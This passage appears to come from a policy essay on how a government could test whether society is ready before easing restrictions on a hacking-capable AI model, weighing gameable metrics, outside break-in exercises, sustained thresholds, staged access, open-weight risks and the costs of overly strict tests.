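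A test based on a single number, such as the share of reported flaws with a fix, is the easiest to game. A government could instead require five measures to pass, covering for example hospitals, power companies and how long organisations take to install fixes. But if society is ready, and each measure then has an independent 90% chance of passing, all five will pass only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Requiring any four raises this to 92%, but lets everyone neglect the hardest one, which might be old industrial software.

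Tests are harder to game when they measure outcomes instead of activity. The number of flaws that developers report and the number of patches that maintainers publish both measure activity. Whether hospitals have installed the patches is closer to what matters. Inspectors could check this on a random sample of machines, which would be like testing cars on the road. Damage from real attacks matters most, but it would show up too late to guide the decision.

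**Exercises by outsiders.** A government could give independent testers the restricted model and have them try to break into organisations it chose at random. If 90 out of 100 resisted, the margin of error from the auditor's formula would be about 6 points, so the true rate could be 85% or 95%. A thousand exercises would reduce the margin to about 2 points but cost ten times as much. The government would have to make participation compulsory, since volunteers would probably be the best defended, and it should keep the date secret. These exercises can also affect real people, as the AISI test of Claude Mythos 5 did.

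Requiring the measure to stay above 80% for **a sustained period**, such as a year, would make it harder to game. A developer that wanted to hold back its reports of new flaws would have to do so all year, and somebody else might report them first. However, each burst of honest reports could push the measure below 80% and restart the year. Counting only flaws more than 90 days old would help, since maintainers would have had time to fix them. Another drawback is delay, because rivals may match the restricted model before the year is up.

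The government could ease restrictions in steps, giving access first to approved defenders, then to business customers, then to everyone, with time at each step to see how people use the model. It could ease when the measure reached 80% and tighten again only if it fell below 75%, so that small movements didn't keep switching access on and off. Companies would find it risky to build products on a model they might lose, and they would lobby hard against any tightening.

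It would help if a government kept secret which organisations it will test and when. It can still publish the measures, the thresholds and the method of drawing samples, so that developers know what they will be tested on. Burnat and Davidson's auditor took this approach.

### What fails for open weights

Once a model's weights are public, the government can't reverse the easing, the developer can see little of how people use the model, and penalties can only deter the next release. The remedies that still work come before release: using several measures, having outsiders run exercises, testing over a sustained period, and testing the versions that attackers could make.

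A government could also delay the release of open weights until equally capable models had been available through developers' own servers for, say, six months without serious harm. This would test the models' capabilities in real use, but a clean record would understate the danger because models on servers have safeguards that users of open weights can remove. The rule would also make open developers wait for their closed competitors, who might be slow to release equally capable models.

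### The cost of a test that is too strict

Every remedy makes a test slower, more expensive or harder to predict, and this affects good products as well as bad ones. Banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible for a secret test and still have a costly failure, and Leitner and Williams cite evidence that regulatory uncertainty reduces lending. An AI developer that can't tell whether it will be allowed to sell a model may not build it, even if the model would have been safe and useful.

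Large developers can cope with tests more easily than small ones. An outside evaluation that costs €10 million is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns €10 billion, and 20% for one that earns €50 million. Large developers can also afford staff to answer every consultation, which would give them more influence over the next version of the test. A readiness trigger avoids part of this problem, because it eases restrictions for all developers at once and small ones don't have to pass a test. But if the restrictions cover models that are bad at hacking, they will hold back safe products for no benefit.

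How strict to be depends on what a mistake would cost. In the earlier example, wrongly easing restrictions does €300 million of damage if the model runs on the developer's servers and €2.4 billion if its weights are public. Suppose waiting another year would remove the risk but cost society €600 million in lost benefits. Easing restrictions on the model on servers is then worthwhile even if society is certainly not ready, because €300 million of damage is less than the cost of waiting. For open weights, easing is worthwhile only if the chance that society is unready is below 25% (600 ÷ 2,400). If an equally capable open model would appear within six months anyway, the mistake would cost only €600 million, and waiting would no longer be worth it.
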